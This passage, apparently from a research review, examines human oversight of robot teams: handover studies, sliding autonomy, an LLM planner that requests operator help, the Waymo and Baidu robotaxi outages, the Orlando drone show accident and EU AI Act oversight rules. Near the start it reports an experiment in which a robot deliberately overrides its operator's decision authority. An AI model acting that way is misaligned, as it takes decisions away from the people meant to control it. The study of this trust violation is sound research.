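Ramchurn and colleagues consider handover crucial to trust, but their experiment did not test this. A master's thesis from Delft, *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), comes closer. Kroon put 30 people in charge of a simulated rescue with two robots. One robot searched by itself, while the other followed the person's instructions. About four minutes into the mission, the first robot ordered the second to help it without asking the person, who was supposed to make such decisions.

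The robot then tried to repair people's trust. For one group, it only promised to do better. For the other, it also became less autonomous and gave them a button to allow or forbid cooperation between the robots. Kroon measured trust before the robot overstepped, just afterwards and at the end, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of repair.

Returning authority may still affect trust. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. People may also react differently to a robot that takes a decision away from them than to one that breaks down. Giving back control directly addresses the robot's conduct in the first case, but after a battery failure the operator has no such complaint. The evidence so far neither supports nor refutes the claim that handover preserves trust.

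A proper test would randomly assign operators to different rules for handling the same robot drop-out. One group would only be notified of the new plan, which would take effect at once. A second group could change the plan and would have to approve it before it took effect. A third would have to press "seen" before the plan took effect but could not change it. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of control from the effect of having to stop and look. A fourth group could have a veto. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

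The test would also need separate ratings of trust in the remaining robots and in the planner, before and after the loss. Some drones should fail because the planner sent them too far, and others for reasons unrelated to it. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups would take about 64 people in each, or 256 for all four groups.

Higher ratings alone would not show that a rule is good. Shaw defines calibration as matching trust to the system's reliability. A test could measure this by asking operators how many of the next ten plans they expect to be sound. Suppose approving plans raises their estimate from seven to nine. Their judgement has improved if nine plans are sound, but they have become more overconfident if only five are. The experiment should therefore include both a good planner and a poor one. If approval raised expectations equally for both, operators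 would be trusting their own involvement rather than the quality of the plans.

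## Trials in which operators take over physical robots and hand them back

A robot may get stuck while carrying out a sound plan that the operator has approved. Someone then has to steer it for a minute, or find out why it stopped, before the planner can use it again. With physical robots, the operator first has to work out where the robot is and what is in its way, and the other robots may have to wait while she does.

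Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006), in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, had three robots build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a robot with an arm pushed the beams in. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, and rolled away unless the crane held them. No robot could do another's job, so when one had trouble with its task, the software could not reassign it and only a person could help.

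The researchers call their method sliding autonomy. It lets control of one part of a task pass from software to a person and back while software keeps controlling the rest of the team.

### One takeover, step by step

If the camera robot loses sight of the bar code on a beam, its software searches for it in a fixed grid pattern. If the search fails, the software requests help from the operator, who works out from the video which way the camera is pointing and turns it towards the beam. The software keeps scanning for the bar code while she does this, because a person can't tell from the video when the software has recognised one. Once it has, the software takes back control of the camera and the assembly continues.

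Most tasks in this system have one part that acts and another that monitors for success or failure, and the operator can take over either one alone. When the arm pushes a beam into a connector, software steers it well, but the gap is about as small as the error in the position measurements. The operator can often judge better from the video whether the beam is in, so she may monitor while the software steers.

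The hand-back worked if the operator did only the task she had taken over. If she used the crane to hold a connector, for example, the camera robot detected that the crane was in place, and the arm brought the beam. But the robots followed a fixed order of tasks, and the system lost coordination if she undid an earlier step or did a later one first. Sellner and colleagues left open how the software could replan from the state she left.

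Operators also rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software prompted them to return it when they took much longer than usual. If the software had calculated that an operator was better at a task, her attempt to hand it back triggered the same calculation, and the software usually returned the task to her at once.

### Predicting who will finish sooner

To decide whether to ask for help, the software predicts how long the task will take with each choice. After $i$ failed attempts of its own, the expected time if it tries again is

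$$E_r(i) = p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,[\,f_i + E(i+1)\,]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds, $s_i$ and $f_i$ are the average durations of a successful and a failed attempt, and $E(i+1)$ is the expected time to finish after one more failure. The software makes the same calculation for the operator and chooses the lower figure. It counts failures because, in the researchers' data, one failure made another more likely.

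In an invented example, the software's first attempt succeeds 75% of the time and its second 40%. A success takes 60 seconds and a failure 120. The operator always succeeds and needs 110 seconds, including the time to look around. If the software goes first and she takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 110) = 102.5 seconds. This is less than 110, so the software should try. If it fails, it should ask her to take over, because a second attempt would raise the expected remaining time from 110 to 162 seconds.

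The answer changes if the operator is busy. If the first attempt has failed and another robot will occupy her for the next 150 seconds, waiting for her takes 260 seconds in total. The software should try again, because most of the wait for her passes during the second attempt, which lowers the expected time to 180 seconds. The real software did not track whether the operator was busy and could send her several requests at once.

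The calculation also leaves out the demand on her time. If she needed only 95 seconds, the software would give her the task from the start. That would save less than four seconds on average but take 95 seconds of her attention, compared with an average of 24 if she helped only after a failure. Sellner and colleagues considered adding labour and repair costs but had not done so.

The durations came from each operator's own record. For a beginner, the software fitted a learning curve to her earlier attempts to predict how long the next would take, until her times levelled off after about 15 to 20 attempts. Timing for a new controller started when control changed hands, so someone who took over a nearly finished task could record a very short time. The software would then overestimate how quickly she could do the whole task.

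### Working out what went wrong

An operator who has been busy elsewhere needs time to understand the robot's situation. Sellner and colleagues measured this time with recordings of docking attempts, not live robots. The 32 participants played a video game between trials. In each trial, they saw a recording and had to choose which of seven errors had made the robot request help. The researchers varied the camera views and showed either a still image or the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds.

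People answered fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of the camera robot's video and a simple drawing of the beam and connector. They took longer with a still image, even though those shown a recording had to finish it before answering. Extra camera views and a 20-second recording made answers more accurate but slower. The test ended when people chose which error had occurred, so it did not measure the time a wrong diagnosis would waste.

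In *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams* (Elmaliah, 2004), a drawing also helped people steering live robots. Twenty-five people each steered the leader of three Sony AIBO robot dogs while the other two followed in a triangle formation. The drawing showed the robots' positions relative to each other, and with it the followers lost sight of the leader less often. On the two easier courses, people did best with the drawing and only the leader's camera. On the hardest, a slalom between two obstacles, they did best with the drawing and all three cameras.

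Both experiments suggest that after a robot drops out, an operator might benefit from a short replay of its video beside a plain diagram of the team. Neither experiment tested this with a robot that had stopped transmitting.

### Reliability and speed in the assembly trials

In a separate experiment with the real robots, Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of building one side of the frame. The robots worked alone, with an operator who helped only when the software requested it, with an operator who could also step in at any time, or under an operator's full control. Two project members served as operators. Each completed 48 trials in random order, and the robots did another 24 alone.

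The robots succeeded in 18 of 24 trials (75%) on their own and in 23 of 24 (96%) when the operators steered everything. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would still appear about 10% of the time. Full steering took an average of 729 seconds for one operator and 911 for the other, compared with 437 to 492 seconds for the other methods. It also produced about twice the workload of the two mixed methods.

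These times leave out failed trials. If a failed attempt took as long as a successful one and the team could start again, the robots alone would need about 584 seconds per completed side, still less than either operator needed. The case for human help therefore depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are. Starting again is easy in a laboratory, but a beam that drifts away in orbit may be impossible to recover.

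Success generally rose with human involvement, but for one operator, helping only on request gave no higher success rate than leaving the robots alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that help on request can only address failures the software detects. While waiting for requests, the operators did another task with the robots' video turned off, so they couldn't notice problems themselves. The same operator was slightly, though not significantly, slower when she was free to step in at any time, perhaps because she interrupted work that the software was doing faster.

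The other operator found help on request frustrating and reported a high workload. Sellner and colleagues suspect that the requests came too often. The software gives more tasks to better operators, so a skilled operator may get another request soon after returning to her other work.

### Why teammates stand idle, and how they can help

While the operator moves the crane, the arm has to wait, because it can't insert a beam into a loose connector. Similarly, if one robot in a formation gets stuck, the others must stop or leave it behind, and a single fault can produce requests from several robots. Drones searching separate areas depend on each other less, so five of them can usually keep working while the operator deals with the sixth. The rule for when to ask the operator therefore puts a higher penalty on each second of waiting in a tightly coordinated team.

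Elmaliah tested whether the waiting robots could help find a disabled one. He disabled one follower in the formation of three robot dogs so that it could neither move nor communicate, and 21 people had to find it using the other two robots' cameras. The task ended when a working robot reached the disabled one.

In one method, the operator steered one robot at a time while the other stood idle. In another, the two robots searched without the operator, spiralling outwards from where their missing teammate should have been. Elmaliah also tried two combinations of these methods. In both, the two robots began searching at once, and the operator took over whichever one's camera showed the missing robot. The other robot then stopped in one combination and kept searching in the other.

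When the second robot kept searching, the team took an average of about 19 seconds both when the lost robot was close to its expected place and when it was behind the other follower, and about 23 seconds when it was far out of position. (The thesis shows these averages only in charts, but its comparison of switching methods implies them.) The table gives the p values for the comparison with each of the other methods.

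| Place of the lost robot | Second robot idle throughout | Robots search alone | Second robot stops at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near its expected place | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Behind the other follower | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Far out of position | 0.02 | < 0.001 | 0.45 |

When the robots guessed the place wrong, continued help from the second robot was clearly faster than leaving everything to the robots. It was significantly faster than an operator with an idle teammate only in the hardest case. Elmaliah used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the expected direction, but did not account for the same people trying every method, which may have hidden real differences.

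The missing robot usually appeared on camera sooner when the other robots started the search than when an operator did, because the robots immediately turned towards the expected place. But once the operator had seen it, she could drive there faster than the cautious software did.

With one method of taking control, the operator had to switch off the search software by hand, and the robot could take a few more steps in the meantime and turn away from what she had just seen. With the other method, the software paused as soon as she took over and resumed when she moved to another robot, so she did not have to restart the search after a takeover. Automatic pausing saved an average of 3.9, 2.8 and 9.0 seconds for the three places when both robots kept searching, but none of these savings was statistically significant, and only nine people had tried the manual method.

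### Telling the planner what has changed

The robot dogs' search ended once they found their teammate, so the software did not need information about what the operator had done. A planner that still has tasks to assign needs this information. If the operator picks up a bottle for a robot without updating the planner, the planner may send the robot back to look for it.

In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), operators reported back in ordinary language. A large language model planned the work of two robots, one with an arm and the other carrying a box, that collected rubbish in a room set up like a home. The model received the result of each action, and after a failure it could try again or send the operator a request for help.

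The model stopped planning when it generated a request for help. The operator put on a headset, steered the arm, placed the object in the box and wrote a short message about the result, for example that one robot had picked up a towel and put it on the other robot. The model then updated its description of the situation and planned the next action.

Twelve people, eleven of them students, tried to collect six items in 25 minutes with each of three methods:

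| Method | Items collected | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator steers both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Operator helps on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Robots alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Help on request was significantly better than no help (p = 0.0058). Without help, the robots collected nothing because they kept repeating failed actions. Sometimes the arm dropped an object, the software didn't detect the loss, and the robot kept searching for it. Items counted only after the second robot delivered them, and the team often got stuck before then.

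The difference between full remote control and help on request was not significant (p = 0.25), but twelve people are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. Help on request did worse mainly with the hard items, which were an empty bottle that tipped over easily and crumpled paper that the camera often missed. Some people answered a request by typing instructions when the robot needed them to steer. Others made the robots collide while placing an item in the box.

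All participants used full remote control first, then gave help on request, then gave no help. Before starting the second method, they had practised steering for half an hour and steered for up to 25 minutes more. This experience may have improved their results, or tiredness may have worsened them. The order can't explain why the robots collected nothing on their own, since nobody was steering them.

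It is unclear whether workload differed across the three methods. Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.064). Mental demand, physical demand and effort did differ, but none of the planned comparisons between pairs of methods was significant. Some participants said that help on request was less tiring.

Hasegawa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of the report from that of the physical help. A fourth method, in which the operator picked up the object but told the planner nothing, would have separated the two. The experiment used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. A newer model might escape more of the loops without help, but it would still need to detect that the arm had dropped something.

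Neither robot dropped out permanently in this experiment, but the same cycle could follow a drop-out. The operator could report that a drone went down after searching half of its area, and the planner could then reallocate only the unsearched half. An incorrect report, such as calling an area clear after looking at only part of it, could do as much harm as no report.

### Search missions with and without an operator

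The robots in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) could do much more by themselves. They belonged to a team from the Australian research agency CSIRO that had tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The robots shared their maps and bid for tasks, and any robot could continue exploring a passage that another had left unfinished.

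The study covers 16 missions. Four were earlier hour-long runs in caves, all with an operator, who took direct control for only 3.6% of the time. The other twelve were half-hour searches on an outdoor test site with rocks, ramps, tunnels and barriers. In each search, three or four robots looked for 16 objects, such as ropes, drills and a dummy representing a survivor. An operator could direct the robots in half of these searches, while in the rest he only reviewed what they found and submitted it for scoring.

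There were two operators, who each searched three courses, first with the power to step in and then without it. Counting the finds that Robinson and colleagues list for each mission gives these scores out of 16:

| Course and operator | Operator could step in | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
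| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The robots found 90 objects in total with an operator's help and 79 without it. Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they included two objects that an operator submitted after time had run out. Seven of the eleven extra finds come from one pair of missions on the second course, where the robots alone had trouble at a narrow passage and missed most of the objects beyond it. On another run of the same course, also without help, they found twice as many.

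The operator did better in three pairs and tied in the other three. If stepping in made no difference, a result this one-sided among the three pairs that weren't ties would occur by chance about one time in four. The missions are therefore modest evidence that operators improve the average result, but they show more clearly that an operator can rescue a search in which robots have come to a standstill.

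Operators steered a robot themselves for only about two minutes per mission on average. Far more often, they marked an area as a priority or gave a robot a point to reach, and the software handled the driving. One robot got through the narrow passage but then stopped because the software generated no new task for it. The operator thought a short push past a chair or a couple of points on the map would have been enough to restart its exploration.

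### What stepping in cost

Both operators reported higher mental, physical and time demands when they could step in. They also took longer to review the objects that the robots had found (an average of 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots worked alone) and to submit them. Part of this gap may be because, when the robots worked alone, the operator had already seen the same objects on the same course in an earlier mission and was not allowed to correct a wrong label or position.

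In one mission, the four-legged Spot fell into a ditch and was out of action for the last ten and a half minutes. The operator saw that one of the two tracked robots was making slow progress and took it over with a joystick. The team still found 14 objects, as many as when the robots worked on their own on the same course, with the same operator and no robot lost for good. But Spot had detected two objects around minute 12 that the operator didn't submit until minute 27, a delay that could matter more to a survivor than an extra find. Steering may explain part of the delay, since the operator said he couldn't do anything else while using the joystick.

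Some losses were less obvious. An operator said he had no direct way of knowing about a motor fault and noticed it only when he returned to the robot and saw that it hadn't moved. After Spot fell, he planned to send another robot behind it in future. In a later mission he kept a tracked robot nearby, which he didn't need but found reassuring. Participants in the Southampton experiment had the same idea when they sent two drones to an important area.

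The team needed two emergency stops for safety when operators could step in and three when they could not. Robinson and colleagues describe this as a 34% reduction in the rate of these stops, but the difference is one stop.

Taking over can also cause damage. In a separate cave run, the operators took control because they did not trust the robots' software, and the robots rolled over and broke some hardware. An operator's emotions could also affect the decision to step in. One operator said that he had intervened more on a day when he was in a bad mood, and he gave "panic" as one of his reasons for switching to direct control when an interviewer asked.

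### Learning when to leave the robots alone

After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would step in less. They were surprised at how much ground the robots covered and how sensibly the robots split up, even when their choices had looked wrong at first. One operator recommended that new operators begin by watching such missions.

Watching recorded missions could be good training, but the lessons would depend on the missions chosen. Trainees who saw only the last course, where the robots found all 16 objects in one run, might wait too long to take over at the next narrow passage, while those who saw only the run with seven finds might take over too often. A trainer would need to show both and stop each recording before the outcome, so the trainee has to decide whether to act.

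In interviews, the two operators expressed more trust, but the interviews did not measure whether that trust matched the robots' reliability. Each operator had taken part in about 100 missions with this system, so even small changes in their views are interesting, but a beginner might react quite differently. Two people are also too few to show how much operators vary.

Robinson and colleagues used experts because the system was too difficult for less experienced staff. Sellner and colleagues had wanted to test newcomers, but after 14 hours of training, the newcomers still took three times as long as experts. In the earlier example of asking for help, if the operator took 330 seconds instead of 110, the software's second attempt would be quicker (294 seconds), so the operator would get the task only after more failures. A rule tuned on experts could therefore work badly for the people who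 later use the robots.

The physical trials also had people present to prevent the worst outcomes. In the Australian missions, a safety pilot with an emergency stop followed each robot, and one operator said this let him worry less about accidents. Hasegawa and colleagues returned their robots to the start after collisions, although timing continued. Without these helpers, an operator would have to watch for danger while dealing with the stuck robot, and a robot that fell into a ditch might block the next one.

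## Incident reports, practitioners' accounts and rules for deployed fleets

Robotaxis carry passengers without a safety driver, so a car that can't continue depends on remote staff or on whoever is nearby. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, needed help at the same time.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises on this decision but doesn't drive the car, which typically then continues by itself.

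Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement of 23 December, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. However, a concentrated burst of requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table takes the start of the power cut from Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* and the other times from the two filings.

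| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1:09 p.m. | The power cut begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| about 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and later gets stuck behind a stalled Waymo car |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

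Waymo writes that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. The fire crew's experience at 2:20 p.m. seems to conflict with that, although the car in their way may have stopped for another reason.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which they could not continue without outside help. Waymo points out that this count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four signals for each stop, so they made most crossings without such a stop.

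In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. This figure is a poor measure of harm, because it counts a car that waited for three minutes the same as one that blocked a street for half an hour. SFMTA complains that the city cannot see how long the stops lasted or where they happened, because Waymo treats those details as confidential. At a city hearing in March, officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

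Waymo has not published how many remote workers were on duty that evening. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian second-hand account, puts the total at about 70, in the United States and the Philippines. If that is roughly right, and only one in ten of the 829 cars had requested help at once, requests would have outnumbered staff.

### Who dealt with the stalled cars

The backlog also took up the time of emergency dispatchers, who made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. According to SFMTA, the dispatchers spent most of this time on hold, and one of them was on the line for 53 minutes. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

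The ambulance in the table arrived 40 minutes late, and a stopped robotaxi delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff were too busy to report everything. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, while the city had records of at least four.

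Firefighters who need to move a driverless car first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the remote worker can't move the car either, she can release control to the firefighters, who then move it themselves. Each step may be reasonable for a single car on a quiet day, but in a power cut the second step depends on a company that already can't respond to all its cars' requests for help.

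The city had a similar but smaller problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. The mayor then texted Waymo, and the company dealt with the problem. He also contacted Waymo directly during the December power cut, but going through the mayor is hardly a practical routine way for a city to reach a robot operator.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports a police officer in Austin as saying that problems with robotaxis are rare but much harder to deal with than problems with a human driver. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support.

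### Waymo's changes and its critics

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. An earlier stop would probably have helped, but refusing new passengers does not clear a car from an intersection. The cars Waymo called back to its depots may also have had to cross intersections with dark signals on the way.

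Missy Cummings, who co-authored the MIT experiments on replan prompts and formerly advised the US road safety regulator, argued that remote staff exist for moments when the automation doesn't respond as it should. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

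More staff would not help if the cars could not contact them. Some experts initially suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile phone service. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered this and other explanations, including that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's later account supports the view that capacity was short, but does not show how well the company sorted the requests.

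The order matters because some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are waiting in a line and each answer takes 30 seconds, a remote worker who starts with the front car lets the cars leave after 30, 60 and 90 seconds, for a total wait of 180 seconds. If she starts at the back, no car can move until the front car gets its answer at 90 seconds, and the total is 270 seconds. By then, her advice to the last car may also be out of date, and that car may have to send another request. Smith suggests that such jams are hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. The rule described earlier, which ranks requests by loss per second and handling time, has the same weakness unless it counts the cars stuck behind.

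Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small. Now it can mark a region as blacked out, and cars there will cross dark signals more decisively. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars in such a region would not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. The company also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which helps it react sooner.

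Reducing the number of requests would shorten the queue far more cheaply than hiring hundreds of extra staff, but it would also remove a human check when intersections are unusually disorderly. The amount of protection lost depends on how often remote workers' answers prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published. Remote workers can also cause mistakes. Blasting News reports that, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote worker told a Waymo car to pass a school bus that had its warning lights on.

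California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the power cut, and the Public Utilities Commission questioned the companies in January 2026. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans. Both filings are arguments by interested parties, not regulatory findings. At the hearing, Waymo did accept full responsibility for "communication gaps" that evening.

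### Where the comparison with a shared mission ends

The San Francisco incident provides no evidence about whether, or how well, people can check a reallocation of work. The cars had not dropped out, since most could still drive and were waiting for permission. Each was on its own trip, so none could take over another's work as a drone can take over an unsearched block. The remote workers answered questions about one car at a time and never had to judge a new plan for the whole fleet.

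It shows that when requests have a common cause, the kind of backlog in the earlier queue calculation can overwhelm even a company with a large fleet and a dedicated support team.

### When the fleet loses contact

On 31 March 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure. Police said nobody was hurt, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

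*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes one passenger's account. His robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road in the evening. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered when he called customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. He could have opened the doors, but stayed inside because of the traffic.

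Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had not explained the cause when the article appeared. If Zhu is right, this was a harder problem than the one in San Francisco, because adding remote staff doesn't help when the cars' requests never reach them.

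When a robot asks for help and gets no answer, what it does next matters most. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside by themselves. Under the industry's classification of automation, a "level 4" car is supposed to manage without a human driver within its operating conditions. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not. Similarly, a search drone may hover, land or fly home when its operator doesn't reply. Hovering over an empty field may do no harm for several minutes, but it could be a serious mistake in the path of a rescue helicopter.

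A few weeks later, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities also told local governments to strengthen safety reviews and stopped companies from expanding or starting new test projects. The suspension applied to Baidu's competitors too, although their cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

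### The Orlando drone show

The robotaxi incidents mainly concern how many requests staff can answer. A drone show accident in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 shows how a person can approve a faulty plan and then have no good way to stop it. Several of the 500 drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

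NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the last minutes before the show. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 drones were on the network about five minutes before the start. The crew then rebooted the whole fleet. All systems showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed, and the countdown began. But the file with the final flight paths had not gone out to the drones. The green lights evidently meant that a drone was ready to fly, but did not confirm that it had the right path.

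The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) summarises several errors in the settings. Someone had entered a centre point for the show that was about five metres off, which led the software to assign drones to incorrect paths. The heading was also wrong by about seven degrees. Together with the rest of the misalignment, this moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A seven-degree rotation moves a drone by about 18 metres if the drone is 150 metres from the point around which the show turns.

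When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update, so two had different positions from the rest. The same thing could happen after a drop-out if one of the five remaining drones never receives the new plan the operator approved. That drone would continue with the old plan, perhaps towards a place where the planner has just sent another drone. A display showing which version of the plan each drone is following would reveal the problem, and the planner could wait for every drone to confirm that it has the new plan before any of them moves.

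Twelve days earlier, the company had also changed the safety buffer of its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from five metres to one metre. The pilot had not updated his laptop, so it still used the old setting, which reduced the safety margin. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the accident was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. It also criticised insufficient oversight.

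After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and their data and let the show continue. He told investigators that this was the safest choice, given the steps needed to pause the show, the flight paths and the difficulty of recovering drones in the air. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident. His decision is hard to judge from that outcome, because nobody knows what would have happened if he had paused. The preliminary report mentions the drone that flew towards the audience before it describes this decision, so a pause might have come too late for the boy.

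The pilot had the authority to stop the show but believed that stopping it would be more dangerous than doing nothing, so that authority had little value. Designers of a drone search could give the operator a safer alternative, such as sending the drones to hover at different heights away from people, but they would have to test it with some drones missing.

The FAA, the US aviation authority, suspended a pilot's licence for several safety violations at the show. The company proposed allowing more time on site before each show, training its pilots further, and having the chief pilot or a deputy verify by phone or another on-call system that the crew had completed all the steps. A second person who is not rushing to meet a start time might well catch a wrong heading. But these measures concern the preparations and would not make it easier to stop a show that has already gone wrong.

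### Eight army aviators and a planning assistant

Accident reports rarely include the opinions of people for whom a planner worked well. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked eight German Army aviators to try one in simulated helicopter missions. They worked in crews of two. One flew the helicopter, while the other commanded the mission and directed several drones that scouted the route ahead. The crews had to transport troops into hostile territory. No drones failed, but the crews had to replan twice in each mission, once because a new order arrived and once because enemy forces threatened a landing site.

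In half of the missions, software watched the commander's plan for the drones. It could warn her that a task was missing or propose a complete new plan. Afterwards, the aviators rated this advice from −3 to +3:

| | Advice on a single task | Advice on a complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| Made sense | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Relieved the commander | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Raised efficiency | +1.2 | 0 |

Five to seven of the aviators gave usable answers about single tasks, but only four did about complete plans. Those four disagreed strongly, with standard deviations of about 2.5 on a scale that ends at 3. Strenzke attributes this to occasional bad proposals, including pointless detours. The ratings fit the earlier argument for changing as little of a plan as possible, but four people's opinions are only weak evidence for it.

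The aviators reported noticeable time pressure when they had to replan in flight. They found the assistant useful for this, but not for planning before take-off, when they had enough time. With its help, their ratings of time pressure on the NASA-TLX fell from 13.7% to 8.3% (p = 0.03). They also knew better what each drone was doing and would do next (p = 0.03), although they already knew this very well without the assistant. Overall workload did not differ significantly, and neither did any of three measures of how well the drones had scouted the helicopter's route.

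All missions with the assistant took place in a simulated southern Germany, and all missions without it took place in the north. One of the four missions also had a different geometry, which made it harder to keep track of vehicles. So some of the difference in time pressure or awareness could come from the missions themselves. Software faults affected the first four aviators so badly that Strenzke put many of the questions only to the other four.

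Strenzke compared plans that followed the aviators' instructions with plans that the software made alone. By the software's own score, the plans it made alone were better on average, and it found the first one slightly sooner when it worked alone (12.8 seconds against 14.2). But the software sent as many drones as possible along the main route, while the aviators usually sent two that way and a third along an alternative route in case they had to abandon the main one.

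The third drone looked like a waste because the software did not reason about probabilities. Some operators in the Southampton experiment had also doubled up their drones, and in both cases people were preparing for a failure that the planner ignored. This suggests that an operator's judgement may be more useful before a drop-out than after it, although neither study measured how much the precautions helped.

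The aviators also preferred to begin with critical decisions, such as which landing site to use, and fill in the rest later, so software that requires a complete plan before it accepts anything would suit them badly. They wanted the software to calculate when each drone task would start and end, but also wanted to be able to change those times. They rejected times that only the software could set (−1.8).

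### Whom the rules expect to step in

Three sets of rules in Europe and the United States affect how people oversee robots, and they differ in what a person must be able to do.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems classed as high-risk effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the flight-planning experiments illustrated. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Act does not cover purely military systems such as the one the aviators tested, and whether it covers a civilian search planner depends on how the planner is used.

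The article requires oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. A regulator could read this as requiring enough staff to handle many simultaneous failures, but the text does not mention such failures or limit how many robots one person may oversee. The duty to provide a safe stop would also be hard to meet for a system like the one in Orlando, where the pilot thought a pause might endanger more people.

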